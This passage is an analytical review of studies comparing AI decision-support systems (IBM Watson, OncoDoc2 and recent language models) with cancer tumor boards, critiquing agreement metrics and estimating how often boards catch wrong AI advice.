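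Watson had processed nearly 15 million pages of medical text by the end of 2015, but *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine* notes that its recommendations came from Memorial Sloan Kettering physicians, who had trained it on how to treat patients with particular characteristics. A doctor might therefore agree with Watson because both were trained in the same hospital's practices. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* provides a hint of this. Three breast cancer experts chose Watson's green option in 78.5% of 223 reviews. The expert who had once worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose it 84% of the time and the others 75%, although the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.1).

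*Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's recommendations with the decisions of the board at the Manipal center in Bengaluru for 638 breast cancers. The board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, and Watson gave its recommendations in 2016. The researchers counted a match if Watson had labeled the board's treatment green or amber. The board then reconsidered the cases without a match in a blinded review, to allow for new drugs and guidelines.

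The published agreement is 93%, up from the 90% the researchers presented at the 2016 conference. *Journal Review* (Coiera, 2018), a critique of the paper, gives the agreement before the second review. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023) breaks down the final figure by label.

| Board decisions | Matched green | Matched green or amber |
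|---|---|---|
| Original, 2014–2016 | 46% | 73% |
| After the second review, 2016 | 62% | 93% |

Watson's recommendations were the same in both rows, so the board's decisions must have changed. The board reconsidered about 170 cases and in roughly three quarters of them switched to a treatment that Watson had labeled green or amber. If the blinding worked, the board can't have been copying Watson. Standards of treatment had probably changed, and the board may also have been inconsistent, like the French mock board that repeated only 70% of earlier decisions. A researcher who scored Watson against the original decisions would have counted about 130 errors in cases where the board later chose one of Watson's options.

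The 93% figure is probably too high. Coiera objects that the board reconsidered only the disagreements, so agreement could rise but not fall. If a second look had turned 10% of the original matches into disagreements, the final figure would have been about 86%, or about 78% if it had turned 20%.

Coiera also notes that the paper doesn't give the number of amber options per patient, and a long list would make a match easy. Two trainee oncologists read the files and entered the data into Watson by hand, and nobody tested whether they would have entered the same case the same way. Three of the paper's 11 authors worked for IBM's Watson Health division.

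In the first comparison, Watson and the board agreed on 79% of cancers that had not spread to distant organs but only 46% of those that had. Doctors often have more drugs to choose from when a cancer has spread. Agreement was also generally lower for patients over 45. Coiera suggests that the board may have been adjusting for older patients' other illnesses in ways that Watson did not.

Oehring and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of decision support, 23 of them on Watson. Average agreement was 72.7% for stage I and II cancers and 73.4% for stages III and IV, again counting amber as a match, but results varied widely between studies. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, found that agreement ranged from 23% to 96% across 26 studies of Watson. Agreement tended to be lower where patients had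 limited access to the treatments Watson recommended, so a low figure from such a hospital may reflect its drug supply more than the judgment of Watson or the board.

### Language models since 2025

More recent studies have used large language models. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, tested ChatGPT on pancreatic cancer cases from a hospital in Leshan, China. Tini, Novi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, asked ChatGPT whether Italian patients with tumors of the central nervous system should have radiotherapy. Palzer, Genchev and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, gave two models the forms that doctors in Aachen, Germany, had used to register patients for the board.

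The colorectal cancer study from Ankara compared Google's general model Gemini with MedGemma, a smaller medical model. Only Gemini received the text of a treatment guideline with each case. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a study in Hyderabad, India, that included many types of cancer. ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026) covers HemaGuide, a system for blood cancers that can consult guidelines, research papers and more than 2,000 past board discussions before it answers.

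| Study | Model | Cases | What had to match | Agreement with the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.2 | 125 pancreatic cancers | One of five broad categories | 95.2% (119 cases) |
| *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* | Gemini 2.5; MedGemma 27B | 300 colorectal cancers | One of six treatment categories | 85.0%; 70.3% |
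| ASCO AI in Oncology | HemaGuide | 555 blood cancers | Treatment recommendation | 81.8% |
| Palzer and colleagues | GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 bile duct cancers | Treatment category | 80%; 56% |
| Palzer and colleagues | GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 liver cell cancers | Treatment category | 66%; 38% |
| Tini and colleagues | GPT-4 | 101 central nervous system tumors | Radiotherapy, yes or no | 76% |
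| ESMO Daily Reporter | GPT-4 or GPT-5 | 106 cancers at 21 sites in the body | Answer to the main clinical question | 54.7% in full, 33% in part |

The studies in this table differ in the cancers, the boards, the amount of information in the files and the definition of a match, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

### How broad categories raise agreement

The pancreatic cancer study has the highest agreement rate and one of the easiest tests. ChatGPT only had to pick the same broad initial strategy as the board, not the same drugs, doses or order of drugs. The stage of the cancer largely determines that strategy. ChatGPT matched the board for all 22 patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs and for all 38 with "borderline resectable" tumors, which surgeons may or may not be able to remove. Liu and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether it did better than a simple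 decision tree would have.

One study comparing ChatGPT with a tumor board analyzed only the 125 cases with complete information, out of 269 the board had discussed. If ChatGPT had matched the board on 70% of the other 144, overall agreement would have been 82%.

Merging categories can raise agreement but never lower it, because two recommendations that match in detail also match in outline. In Hyderabad, the AI and the board fully agreed on the aim of treatment in 84.6% of cases but on the main clinical question in only 54.7%. The average score, which gives half credit for partial matches, was 1.42 out of 2, or 71% of the maximum. A reader could therefore take 55%, 71% or 85% as the study's agreement rate.

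Agreement can fall when reviewers also compare the details of treatment, and the size of the drop varies between models. In the Ankara study, Gemini's agreement with the board fell only from 85.0% to 81.7% when reviewers also considered details such as the chemotherapy regimen, while MedGemma's fell from 70.3% to 57.0%. In the radiotherapy study, ChatGPT and a human expert both recommended treatment in 45 cases, but they chose the same area to irradiate in only 30 of them.

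An AI recommendation can name the right type of treatment but the wrong drug, dose or radiation target, which can seriously harm a patient. A study that compares only broad treatment categories counts this error as a success.

Measuring a model by its agreement with the board can also make a cautious model look worse than it is. In Aachen, Claude recommended more tests in 22 of the 50 bile duct cancer cases, while the board did so in three. Nineteen of those 50 patients had no tissue sample confirming the diagnosis, so some of Claude's recommendations for more tests may have been sensible. The researchers counted them as disagreements unless the board had also recommended more tests.

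### Using the board as the answer key

Tini and colleagues also gave the summaries that ChatGPT received to a radiation oncologist from outside the board. This specialist agreed with the board in 90% of cases, more often than ChatGPT did, which suggests that at least some of ChatGPT's disagreements were more than ordinary differences between experts.

Whether ChatGPT recommended radiotherapy too often or too rarely depends partly on whether the board or the European guidelines were right. In 18 of its 24 disagreements with the board, ChatGPT recommended radiotherapy and the board did not, which suggests overtreatment. The researchers also compared ChatGPT with the guidelines in 61 straightforward cases. It disagreed with them in 14, each time omitting radiotherapy that the guidelines called for, which suggests undertreatment. The board itself often omitted radiotherapy that the guidelines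 recommended, which the researchers attribute to tailoring treatment to the patient.

Palzer and colleagues followed up some of the disagreements. The Aachen board had recommended surgery for four bile duct cancer patients when ChatGPT advised against operating or recommended getting more information first. Surgeons removed the whole tumor in two patients without serious complications, and both were still alive at follow-up. In the other two, surgeons found during the operation that they couldn't remove the cancer, and both patients have since died. The board had also referred four patients with liver cell cancer for surgery against ChatGPT's advice. Two had a successful operation, and the other two received different treatments instead, including one that ChatGPT had suggested for that patient.

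Eight patients are too few to show whether ChatGPT or the board was right more often, and nobody knows how these patients would have done on the other plan. But if we scored ChatGPT only by its agreement with the board, all eight cases would count as ChatGPT's errors.

In Hyderabad, the investigators judged whether the AI's or the board's recommendation was better when the two only partly matched. They preferred the AI's in 19.8% of all cases and the board's in 13.2%. The board's decision can't be used as the correct answer in cases where reviewers think the AI did better.

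Some disagreements between AI and boards involve no mistake. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which Oncoguide, Dutch software that follows guidelines as a decision tree, matched boards in 81% of 109 colorectal cancer cases. In 92% of the mismatches, the guideline had no recommendation for the patient. In a later study of the same software, the reason boards gave most often for departing from its colorectal cancer advice was that the patient could join a clinical trial.

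The Ankara researchers tried to measure safety separately from agreement. Two senior members of the board, without knowing which model had written a recommendation, rated 83.7% of Gemini's recommendations as safe and the rest as potentially risky or harmful. The researchers ran MedGemma a second time at a higher "temperature," a setting that makes a model's output more varied. Its full agreement with the board rose from 57.0% to 62.3%, but the share of its recommendations rated safe barely changed, from 62.3% to 62.7%. The safety ratings aren't independent of the board, because its own members may regard a departure from its decision as risky.

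### The Split lung cancer study

In *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026) had outside experts grade both the AI's recommendations and the board's decisions, so that neither was treated as the correct answer. They used 100 cases from the University Hospital of Split in Croatia. The board discussed 50 of them before its members knew about the study, and the other 50 after the researchers had told the members that their decisions would be compared with an AI's. The board didn't see the AI's recommendations in either phase.

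The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They gave both models the documents prepared for the meeting, including medical histories, laboratory results and the written reports on scans and tissue samples. Some files were incomplete or out of order, as they are in practice. Each model had to recommend further scans, further tissue tests and treatment.

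Two lung oncologists from hospitals in Mostar and Osijek graded the recommendations from 1 to 5, without labels showing whether each came from the board or a model. They worked independently and then settled their differences by discussion. The table gives the average grades.

| | Board unaware of the comparison | Board aware of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking, mean of three grades | 4.90 | 4.79 |
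| DeepSeek, mean of three grades | 4.56 | 4.54 |
| Board, one overall grade | 4.14 | 4.34 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, treatment only | 4.82 | 4.46 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, overall usefulness | 4.82 | 4.50 |

GPT-5-Thinking scored 0.76 points above the board in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. DeepSeek's lead over the board was clear only in the first phase. The study is good evidence that a language model can work from real, untidy files and produce recommendations that outside specialists rate at least as highly as a board's. Viculin and colleagues expect newer models to do as well or better.

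The size of the lead is less certain because the graders scored the models and the board differently. A model's main score is the average of its grades for scans, tissue tests and treatment, while the board received a single grade for its whole decision. A model that earned a 5 for scans, a 5 for tissue tests and a 2 for treatment would average 4.0, close to the board's usual grade, even though its treatment advice was poor. The graders might well have given a board with the same plan a 2 overall.

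The models' score for overall usefulness, which also covered safety and completeness, is the closest equivalent to the board's grade. GPT-5-Thinking led on that score by 0.68 in the first phase but by only 0.16 in the second, and the smaller lead could easily be due to chance. Most of its lead in the second phase came from its advice on tests.

Many of the models' grades were also at or near the maximum of 5. Because of this ceiling effect, the scale can't separate good advice from excellent advice, and small differences in the graders' standards can greatly affect the results. Before their discussion, the two graders gave the board the same grade in only 31% of cases (kappa 0.17). One was considerably stricter, and the final grades averaged close to those of the more lenient grader.

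The blinding may not have worked fully either. The researchers had told the models to write a structured report with a case summary and guideline references, and GPT-5-Thinking's answers were roughly 1,000 words long. An experienced oncologist could probably tell such a report from the minutes of a meeting. Viculin and colleagues acknowledge that a complete checklist may score well on this kind of scale. A board that writes only two lines may have reached an equally good decision.

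The board's grade rose from 4.14 to 4.34 once its members knew about the comparison, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.13). The researchers conclude that awareness didn't measurably change the board's decisions. With 50 different patients in each phase, the data are consistent with anything from no improvement to a gain of almost half a point, about as large as GPT-5-Thinking's lead. We also can't infer from this result how the board would have responded to the AI's advice.

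The paper's most useful evidence on error-catching is its review of the worst recommendations, those graded 1 or 2 for treatment or usefulness. GPT-5-Thinking had none in the first phase and three in the second, while DeepSeek had nine and seven. Some called for aggressive treatment before anyone had confirmed that the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. One was for immunotherapy in a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot, with no discussion of the danger to the blood vessels. Another treated a fast-growing tumor as a slow-growing one.

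A specialist who knew the patient's file would have a fair chance of noticing such errors, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't review the board's worst decisions in the same way, so we can't compare how often the board and GPT-5-Thinking made dangerous mistakes. GPT-5-Thinking's low error rate would also make it difficult to test how well the board catches errors. If the board had reviewed all 100 of the model's recommendations and caught two of the three bad ones, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from 9% to 99%.

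### Why agreement doesn't give a catch rate

Suppose 100 patients each have one right treatment, and an AI and a board agree in 85 cases. The table shows three ways this could happen. The last column shows the catch rate if the board saw the AI's advice and rejected everything that differed from its own plan.

| Both make the same error | Only the AI is wrong | Only the board is wrong | AI errors in total | Catch rate |
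|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 67% |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 33% |

A concordance study measures how often an AI's recommendations match a board's decisions. If they match in 85 of 100 cases, the study reports 85% concordance, which doesn't show whether the AI or the board was right in the other 15. Errors that the AI and the board share count as agreement, so they make the AI look better, and they are also the errors a board is least likely to catch.

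*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* compared recommendations from ChatGPT and a tumor board for 30 patients in Brandenburg, Germany, against a guideline. The results give some idea of how common shared errors might be. ChatGPT and the board each followed the guideline in 21 cases, including 17 in which both did. Only ChatGPT departed from it in four cases, only the board in four, and both in five. If the departures had been independent, we would expect both to depart in about three cases.

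ChatGPT departed from the guideline in the main treatment strategy in five of the 30 cases, and in four of those five the board had departed from it too. A board like this might have approved some of ChatGPT's most serious departures because it had made similar choices, although it could still have objected if its own departures were different. Thirty cases are too few to be confident of the overlap, and a departure from a guideline isn't always an error.

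In the second phase of the Split study, the two models tended to score higher on cases where the board scored lower. This would support human review, because the board would do best on the cases the AI handles worst. The pattern did not appear in the first phase. The researchers ran many such comparisons, so the second-phase result may be due to chance.

The design of some systems could make them more likely to share a board's errors. HemaGuide looks up past board discussions when it handles complicated cases, which probably helps it give advice that a board finds reasonable but could also pass on a board's bad habits. Its agreement with board decisions held up at a second hospital, so it isn't merely repeating one board's preferences, but hospitals in the same country can share habits.

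These studies wouldn't show how well boards review AI recommendations even if the correct recommendation were known for every case. The catch rates in the table assume that board members keep their own plan after reading the AI's. Some might accept a wrong recommendation because it is well written and cites a guideline, and others might notice and correct a mistake of their own. To learn which happens more often, researchers have to show the AI's advice to a board and record how the board responds, as the Manipal group did in a later study of 1,000 cases.

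## Studies in which boards saw the AI's recommendation

Few researchers have shown an AI's advice to a board and recorded what the board did with it. The two large reviews of decision support for boards focused on agreement between the software and the boards. Oehring and colleagues excluded articles on how software influences what boards do, and Wu and colleagues excluded studies that dealt only with its influence on behavior. The main evidence comes from a large Indian study of Watson, small German and Scandinavian studies of newer tools, and French research on an older program called OncoDoc2. Only the French research comes close to measuring how often boards catch errors.

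### A thousand cases at the Manipal center

After comparing Watson with its board's decisions on 638 breast cancers, the Manipal center in Bengaluru ran a study in which the board saw Watson's advice. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues reported the results in *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, a short abstract at an American oncology conference in 2019. The cases were breast, lung, colon and rectal cancers that the board discussed between 2016 and 2018. In 288 of them, the cancer had spread to distant organs.

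The board first made its own decision. It then saw Watson's recommendation and the supporting evidence, and could revise its decision. So the "blinded" in the title can apply only to the first decision. The researchers asked the board to explain any change.

The board changed 136 decisions (13.6%). It attributed 55% of the changes (about 75 patients) to recent evidence Watson provided for a newer treatment, and 30% to a better personalized alternative Watson offered. It attributed the other 15% to new insights from the patient's genetic and clinical data and from growing clinical experience.

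Somashekhar and colleagues call the 13.6% an "incremental advantage," which assumes that every change improved the plan. They don't report that any outside expert compared the old and new plans, so the only judge was the board that had just changed its mind. A board that had switched to a worse treatment would probably give the same kinds of reasons. An outside oncologist could check the most common reason by reading the evidence that Watson cited for those 75 or so patients and deciding whether it justified the newer treatment.

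The board might have made some of the changes without Watson. In the earlier study, the same board reconsidered cases without seeing Watson's advice and switched to one of Watson's options in roughly three quarters of them. The researchers could have measured how often such changes happen by asking the board to reconsider a random half of the cases without advice.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The table shows the number of patients with each cancer multiplied by the reported rate of agreement between Watson and the board.

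| Cancer | Patients | Reported agreement | Implied matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 620 | 92% | 570 |
| Lung | 130 | 89% | 116 |
| Colon | 126 | 81% | 102 |
| Rectum | 124 | 93% | 115 |
| All four | 1,000 | 92% | 903 |

The four rows add up to 903 matches, or about 90%, but the abstract gives 92% for all cancers combined, a difference too large to be explained by rounding.

A larger problem is that Somashekhar and colleagues don't say when they measured agreement. If they measured it before the board saw Watson's advice, the board and Watson disagreed in only 80 cases at 92% agreement, or 97 at 90%. Yet the board changed 136 decisions, so at least 39 of the changes would have come in cases where it already agreed with Watson. That is possible, because a board might move from a treatment Watson labeled "for consideration" to one it labeled "recommended," but the abstract doesn't mention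 such moves.

The numbers are easier to reconcile if agreement was measured after the board made its changes. If all 136 changes turned a disagreement into a match, agreement would have been 78.4% at first, with 216 disagreements. The board would have adopted Watson's plan in 136 of these and kept its own in 80.

Even that reading doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody determined how often Watson was wrong. Suppose it was wrong in 100 of the 216 disagreements. The abstract's figures would then fit a board that caught 80% of those errors or one that caught none. The board caught 80% if Watson was wrong in all 80 cases where the board kept the original plan. If Watson was right in all 80, the board missed every error and switched to a wrong treatment 100 times.

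IBM had an interest in the result. Sepúlveda, the second author, had retired from IBM Research. Fierce Healthcare's *IBM Watson Health touts recent studies* counts the abstract among 22 studies that IBM Watson Health presented at the conference. Nathan Levitan, a chief medical officer at IBM Watson Health, told Fierce Healthcare that the doctors found Watson's information "so compelling they actually changed their treatment decisions." Doctors can also find wrong advice compelling, so a study of how AI advice influences their decisions needs to count harmful changes as carefully as helpful ones.

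Studies of individual doctors suggest that the AI's influence depends heavily on the doctor's experience. Oehring and colleagues describe a study by Xu and colleagues in which ten oncologists recommended treatments for breast cancer patients before and after seeing Watson's options. The oncologists changed only 5% of their decisions, and in about a third of those they kept their own treatment and added Watson's as an equal alternative.

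Novices changed their decisions far more often. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, new oncologists changed their decisions in 39% of cases after seeing Watson's options and data on how other patients had fared. Their agreement with Watson rose from 75.5% to 95.3%, while the breast cancer experts in the same study agreed with Watson only 87.9% of the time. If the cases were comparable, the novices accepted some of Watson's options that experts would have turned down. We don't know whether those options were wrong, but we would expect this pattern from over-reliance, and it would look like a success if we only counted changed decisions.

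### The reports of unsafe advice from Watson

In July 2018, the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by Watson. According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, the documents were slides that the deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health had presented in summer 2017. Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) gives an example in which Watson recommended giving a patient with severe bleeding a drug that can cause severe or fatal bleeding.

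IBM's medical specialists and its customers had found the bad recommendations. According to the slides, the problem was how IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained the software. They had used a few hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data, and had relied on the opinions of a few specialists, according to *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

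These accounts all draw on STAT's article, so they aren't independent evidence. None links the discovery of the bad advice to a tumor board. A customer's doctor could have noticed it in a board meeting, in the clinic or while trying out the software, and IBM's specialists may have found their examples in testing.

The reports show that people noticed some of Watson's dangerous advice, but not what share of it, because an error that nobody notices produces no complaint and doesn't appear on a slide. According to Nextgov, Watson had helped in the care of more than 84,000 patients, but nobody has published how many of its recommendations were wrong.

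The error in the bleeding example also seems easy to catch. The drug's danger was general medical knowledge, and a presenting doctor would usually mention a patient's severe bleeding. Catching such an error would be weak evidence that a board could catch a plausible but outdated chemotherapy regimen.

The board in the Manipal study reviewed Watson's advice from 2016 to 2018, and IBM's slides about unsafe advice date from the middle of that period. Somashekhar and colleagues report no unsafe recommendation among their 1,000 cases. Perhaps there were none, since the problems may have affected other cancers or an earlier version of the software. Otherwise the board either rejected the unsafe advice, which the researchers didn't count, or accepted it, which would put it among the 136 changes they counted as an advantage.

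### Seventeen patients in Mainz

The head and neck board in Mainz is the best documented example of a working board that saw advice from language models. Buhr and colleagues gave the registration documents of 17 patients to two small models, Google's gemma-3-12b and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which ran on an ordinary laptop so that no patient data left the hospital. Board members didn't know in advance which cases the researchers had chosen. They saw both models' recommendations only after reaching a decision, which they could then amend.

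The board amended one of the 17 decisions (6%, 95% confidence interval 0% to 29%). A scan had shown something unrelated to the main tumor, and nobody had followed it up. The board noticed this because of Gemma's output and added a follow-up examination to its recommendation. This is useful, but human review is meant to catch errors in the AI's recommendations, and this error was the board's own.

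The members also saw a lot of poor advice. After each case, they could fill in an anonymous questionnaire about each model's recommendation that asked, among other things, whether following it might harm the patient. They answered yes in 25 of 93 ratings for gemma (27%) and 14 of 83 for gpt-oss (17%). In written comments, they pointed out errors such as a mistaken reason for radiotherapy and confusion between treatment before and after surgery. One model also invented the word "pulmocarcinoma."

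The board's only amendment was the follow-up examination, so it evidently adopted none of this advice. For five patients, gpt-oss required a PET-CT, a scan that shows active tissue throughout the body, before recommending anything further. Some members criticized this in their comments, and the board itself recommended the scan for only one of the 17 patients.

That is a good record, but the study's design made it very unlikely that the board would accept a wrong recommendation. The board had committed to a plan before it saw the models' recommendations. The ethics committee allowed a change only if a model raised a point that the board had overlooked or misjudged, so members couldn't defer to a model just because they found it convincing. Members also saw two recommendations side by side. For seven patients, gpt-oss gave no clear treatment recommendation while gemma did, which would have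 alerted members to the models' limits. A hospital that shows its board one confident recommendation at the start of the discussion would remove all three protections.

The hazard ratings can't serve as a catch rate either, because individual members gave them and nobody checked them against an outside standard. On average, five or six members rated each recommendation, though 11 were usually present. Gemma's 25 warnings could mean that every rater objected to its advice on four or five patients, or that one or two raters objected on nearly every patient while the others saw no danger. The first pattern would suggest that members reliably recognize harmful advice, and the second that most raters missed the danger or a few were too cautious. A questionnaire like this could show how often individual members notice an error if researchers published the warnings case by case and asked outside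 specialists which advice was dangerous.

Board members said that gemma's advice could improve the decision in 30% of ratings, and gpt-oss's in 23%, but the board changed only one decision. The same research group had asked a similar question in an earlier study with 25 invented patients, *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models* (Buhr, Ernst and colleagues, 2025). Four board members thought that a model's advice might have improved the decision in 17% of ratings, but the board never reconsidered its decisions. Members' opinions about whether advice could help are therefore a poor guide to how often a board would act on it, and they may be just as poor a guide to whether it would act on bad advice.

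Buhr and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 240 patients to detect a difference between models in how often they improve a board's decision. Their study had 17, so it mainly shows that the procedure is practical. Preparing each case took about 15 minutes, and discussing the models' advice took a few minutes more. Together, that is still longer than many boards spend on an entire case.

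### A risk model at four Danish and Norwegian centers

In a simulation with colorectal cancer boards, members could see the software's output while they were deciding, which is closer to normal use. *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support* (Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues, 2026) describes this simulation, which tested AID-SURG, a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying within a year of planned surgery for colorectal cancer. The model sorts patients into group A (under 1%), B (1% to 5%), C (5% to 15%) or D (over 15%). Doctors use the group to help choose how intensively to prepare the patient for the operation, for example with exercise and better nutrition.

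Boards at four centers each held four mock meetings in their usual rooms. They discussed the same 24 real patients, who had already had surgery elsewhere. Each board discussed every patient once, six per meeting, for a total of 96 decisions across the four centers. In one meeting, the board had only the usual written referral, and in another it also saw the model's risk group. In the other two, it used MDT+, a program that displays the patient's data in a fixed layout, once without the model's risk group and once with it. The board proposed a treatment and assigned its own risk group for each patient.

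Bräuner and colleagues list all 96 decisions but don't total the matches for each setup. Counting them from their table gives the following.

| What the board saw | Board's risk group matched the model's |
|---|---|
| Referral only | 21 of 24 |
| Referral and the model's risk group | 16 of 24 |
| MDT+ only | 20 of 24 |
| MDT+ and the model's risk group | 20 of 24 |

Boards matched the model in 36 of 48 decisions when they could see its recommendation and in 41 of 48 when they couldn't. If they had been copying it, we would expect the opposite. But the difference of five decisions could easily be chance, and most of it comes from a single meeting in which one board departed from the model for four of its six patients. The results show no sign of widespread copying, but the sample is far too small to rule it out.

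Boards that could see the model's risk group chose a different one in 12 cases, and in eight of those they chose a lower-risk group. We can't tell whether they were correcting the model or making a mistake. A patient with a 20% risk of death will probably survive, so one patient's survival doesn't prove the estimate wrong. To find out whether the model or the boards estimated risk better, researchers would need the outcomes of hundreds of patients.

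The treatments the boards proposed seem to have depended more on the center than on the software. For two of the patients, centers A and B proposed removing the right side of the colon, while centers C and D proposed immunotherapy. The split was the same for both patients, even though the four centers had different tools for each one. Local preference also made the Dutch and French boards disagree, and showing the boards a patient's risk did not remove it here.

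In one case, a single remark swayed most of a board. A woman had a bleeding tumor where the small intestine joins the colon, and she needed repeated transfusions. Her low blood count, poor general condition and other illnesses put her in group D. Many members were wondering whether to operate at all when a surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" Most of the team then came to agree that an operation could improve her quality of life and her chance of survival, because removing the tumor would stop the blood loss.

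The surgeon pointed out that the patient's bleeding, which everyone already knew about and which raised her estimated risk, was also the reason to operate. The estimate may have been right, but an accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision if the board takes "high risk" to mean "don't operate." Checking the software's accuracy would not reveal that error. The board may not have been resisting the model here, though, because a colleague later recalled the remark as coming from the first simulation, in which the boards by design didn't see the model's prediction.

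In interviews, some participants worried that they would question the model less once they used it every day. Others feared that high-risk labels would lead surgeons to withhold operations that patients needed. Many surgeons also thought that their own estimates were close to the model's but that their colleagues' weren't. The study can't test whether habit makes boards less critical, because each board saw the model in only two meetings.

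The results of Bräuner and colleagues' study may also be too favorable to the software, MDT+. Ismail Gögenur, one of the researchers, founded and owns shares in the company that sells it. Bräuner and colleagues acknowledge that the participating clinicians tended to be those most interested in the tool, and that people may be less critical of software when no real patient depends on the decision. Of the 28 participants, 19 were surgeons. In five of the 16 meetings, a member of the research team stood in for an absent specialist.

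### When OncoDoc2 gave French boards wrong advice

OncoDoc2, a much simpler system than Watson or a language model, turns breast cancer treatment guidelines into a decision tree. As *Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models* describes it, the user answers questions about the patient, and each answer leads to the next question until the program reaches a recommended treatment. The tree uses 69 facts about the patient and has 2,305 possible paths.

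*Supporting multidisciplinary staff meetings for guideline-based breast cancer management* (2007) reports that boards at the Tenon hospital in Paris agreed with the local guideline 79% of the time before they began using the software in their meetings and 93% afterward. Wu and colleagues give the exact figures as 79.2% and 93.4%. Oehring and colleagues give 72.9% for the earlier period, which looks like 79.2 with two digits swapped. Most of the earlier departures from the guideline were missing steps in the treatment plan, and these became much rarer. The software helped in a similar way to gemma in Mainz, by reminding the board of something it had left out.

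Comparing two periods can't rule out other causes of the improvement, but there has also been a randomized trial. In *Which patients may benefit from the use of a decision support system*, researchers searched the trial's data for combinations of patient characteristics associated with departures from the guideline, and found fewer such combinations among boards that used OncoDoc2. *Which breast cancer decisions remain non-compliant with guidelines* reports that even in routine use, 8.3% of 1,624 decisions between 2007 and 2009 departed from the guideline.

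*Physicians' Attitudes Towards the Advice of a Guideline-Based Decision Support System*, by Bouaud, Spano and colleagues, examines cases in which the software was wrong, whereas the evidence so far concerns cases in which it was right. The study covers 394 decisions that boards at three hospitals made with OncoDoc2. In 21.3% of them, someone had entered the patient's data incorrectly, which led the program to recommend a treatment that the guideline didn't recommend for that patient. The researchers could identify these errors from the guideline, without assuming that the board was right.

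Their abstract gives percentages, from which we can reconstruct the approximate number of decisions in each group.

| | Board followed the proposal | Board did not follow it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal agreed with the guideline | 279 | 31 | 310 |
| Proposal did not agree with the guideline | 18 | 66 | 84 |
| Total | 297 | 97 | 394 |

The boards rejected 66 of the 84 wrong proposals, a catch rate of 79% (95% confidence interval roughly 68% to 87%). They did not follow 31 of the 310 right ones, a false rejection rate of 10%. The boards agreed with the software on 75.4% of all proposals, but neither rate can be calculated from that figure alone.

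The 79% includes every case in which the board rejected a wrong proposal, whatever it chose instead. In 55 of the 84 cases, the board also chose a treatment that followed the guideline, so by this stricter standard it caught 65% of the errors. In about 11 others, it replaced the software's wrong treatment with another that the guideline didn't recommend. About eight of the 31 rejections of right advice still ended in a treatment that followed the guideline, presumably because the guideline allowed more than one. Excluding these would lower the false rejection rate.

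Bouaud and colleagues attribute the 18 decisions that followed wrong advice to automation bias. Some of those boards might have chosen the same treatment without the software, since boards depart from guidelines for many reasons. But there is evidence that the wrong advice did harm. At three Paris-area hospitals that used OncoDoc2, about 90% of 163 board decisions made without the program followed the guideline. At that rate, we would expect about 76 of the 84 decisions to follow the guideline if the boards had ignored the wrong proposals, but only 55 did.

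The wrong proposals weren't assigned at random, so the comparison isn't a fair experiment. Users may have made more mistakes when entering complicated cases, which boards would have handled less well anyway. A misunderstanding of the patient's condition, shared by the user and the rest of the board, may also have caused both the wrong entry and the wrong decision. Still, a gap of 21 decisions out of 84 is large, and the cases would have to differ markedly in difficulty to explain all of it.

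This is the only study here that supports an estimate of a catch rate, because a real board received the wrong advice during ordinary work and the researchers had a standard other than the board's own decision. However, the estimate covers only data-entry errors. OncoDoc2's rules were sound, but when people typed in wrong answers, the program recommended a treatment suited to a somewhat different patient, for instance one whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes when this patient's hadn't. Specialists who had just heard the correct facts had a good chance of seeing that the proposal didn't fit.

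A language model's error can be harder to spot than one of OncoDoc2's, because its answer may contain a fluent argument for the wrong treatment even when all the facts of the case are correct. OncoDoc2 offered no such argument about the individual patient. We also don't know how often boards noticed that OncoDoc2's proposal was wrong, because a board that had already made its decision and never looked at the screen would still count as having rejected the advice.

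Some of the 84 proposals may also have been defensible treatments that the guideline didn't recommend. With only 18 accepted proposals, excluding a few such cases would change the catch rate noticeably. Excluding five accepted proposals as defensible would raise it to 66 of 79, or 84%. Excluding ten rejected proposals instead would lower it to 56 of 74, or 76%.

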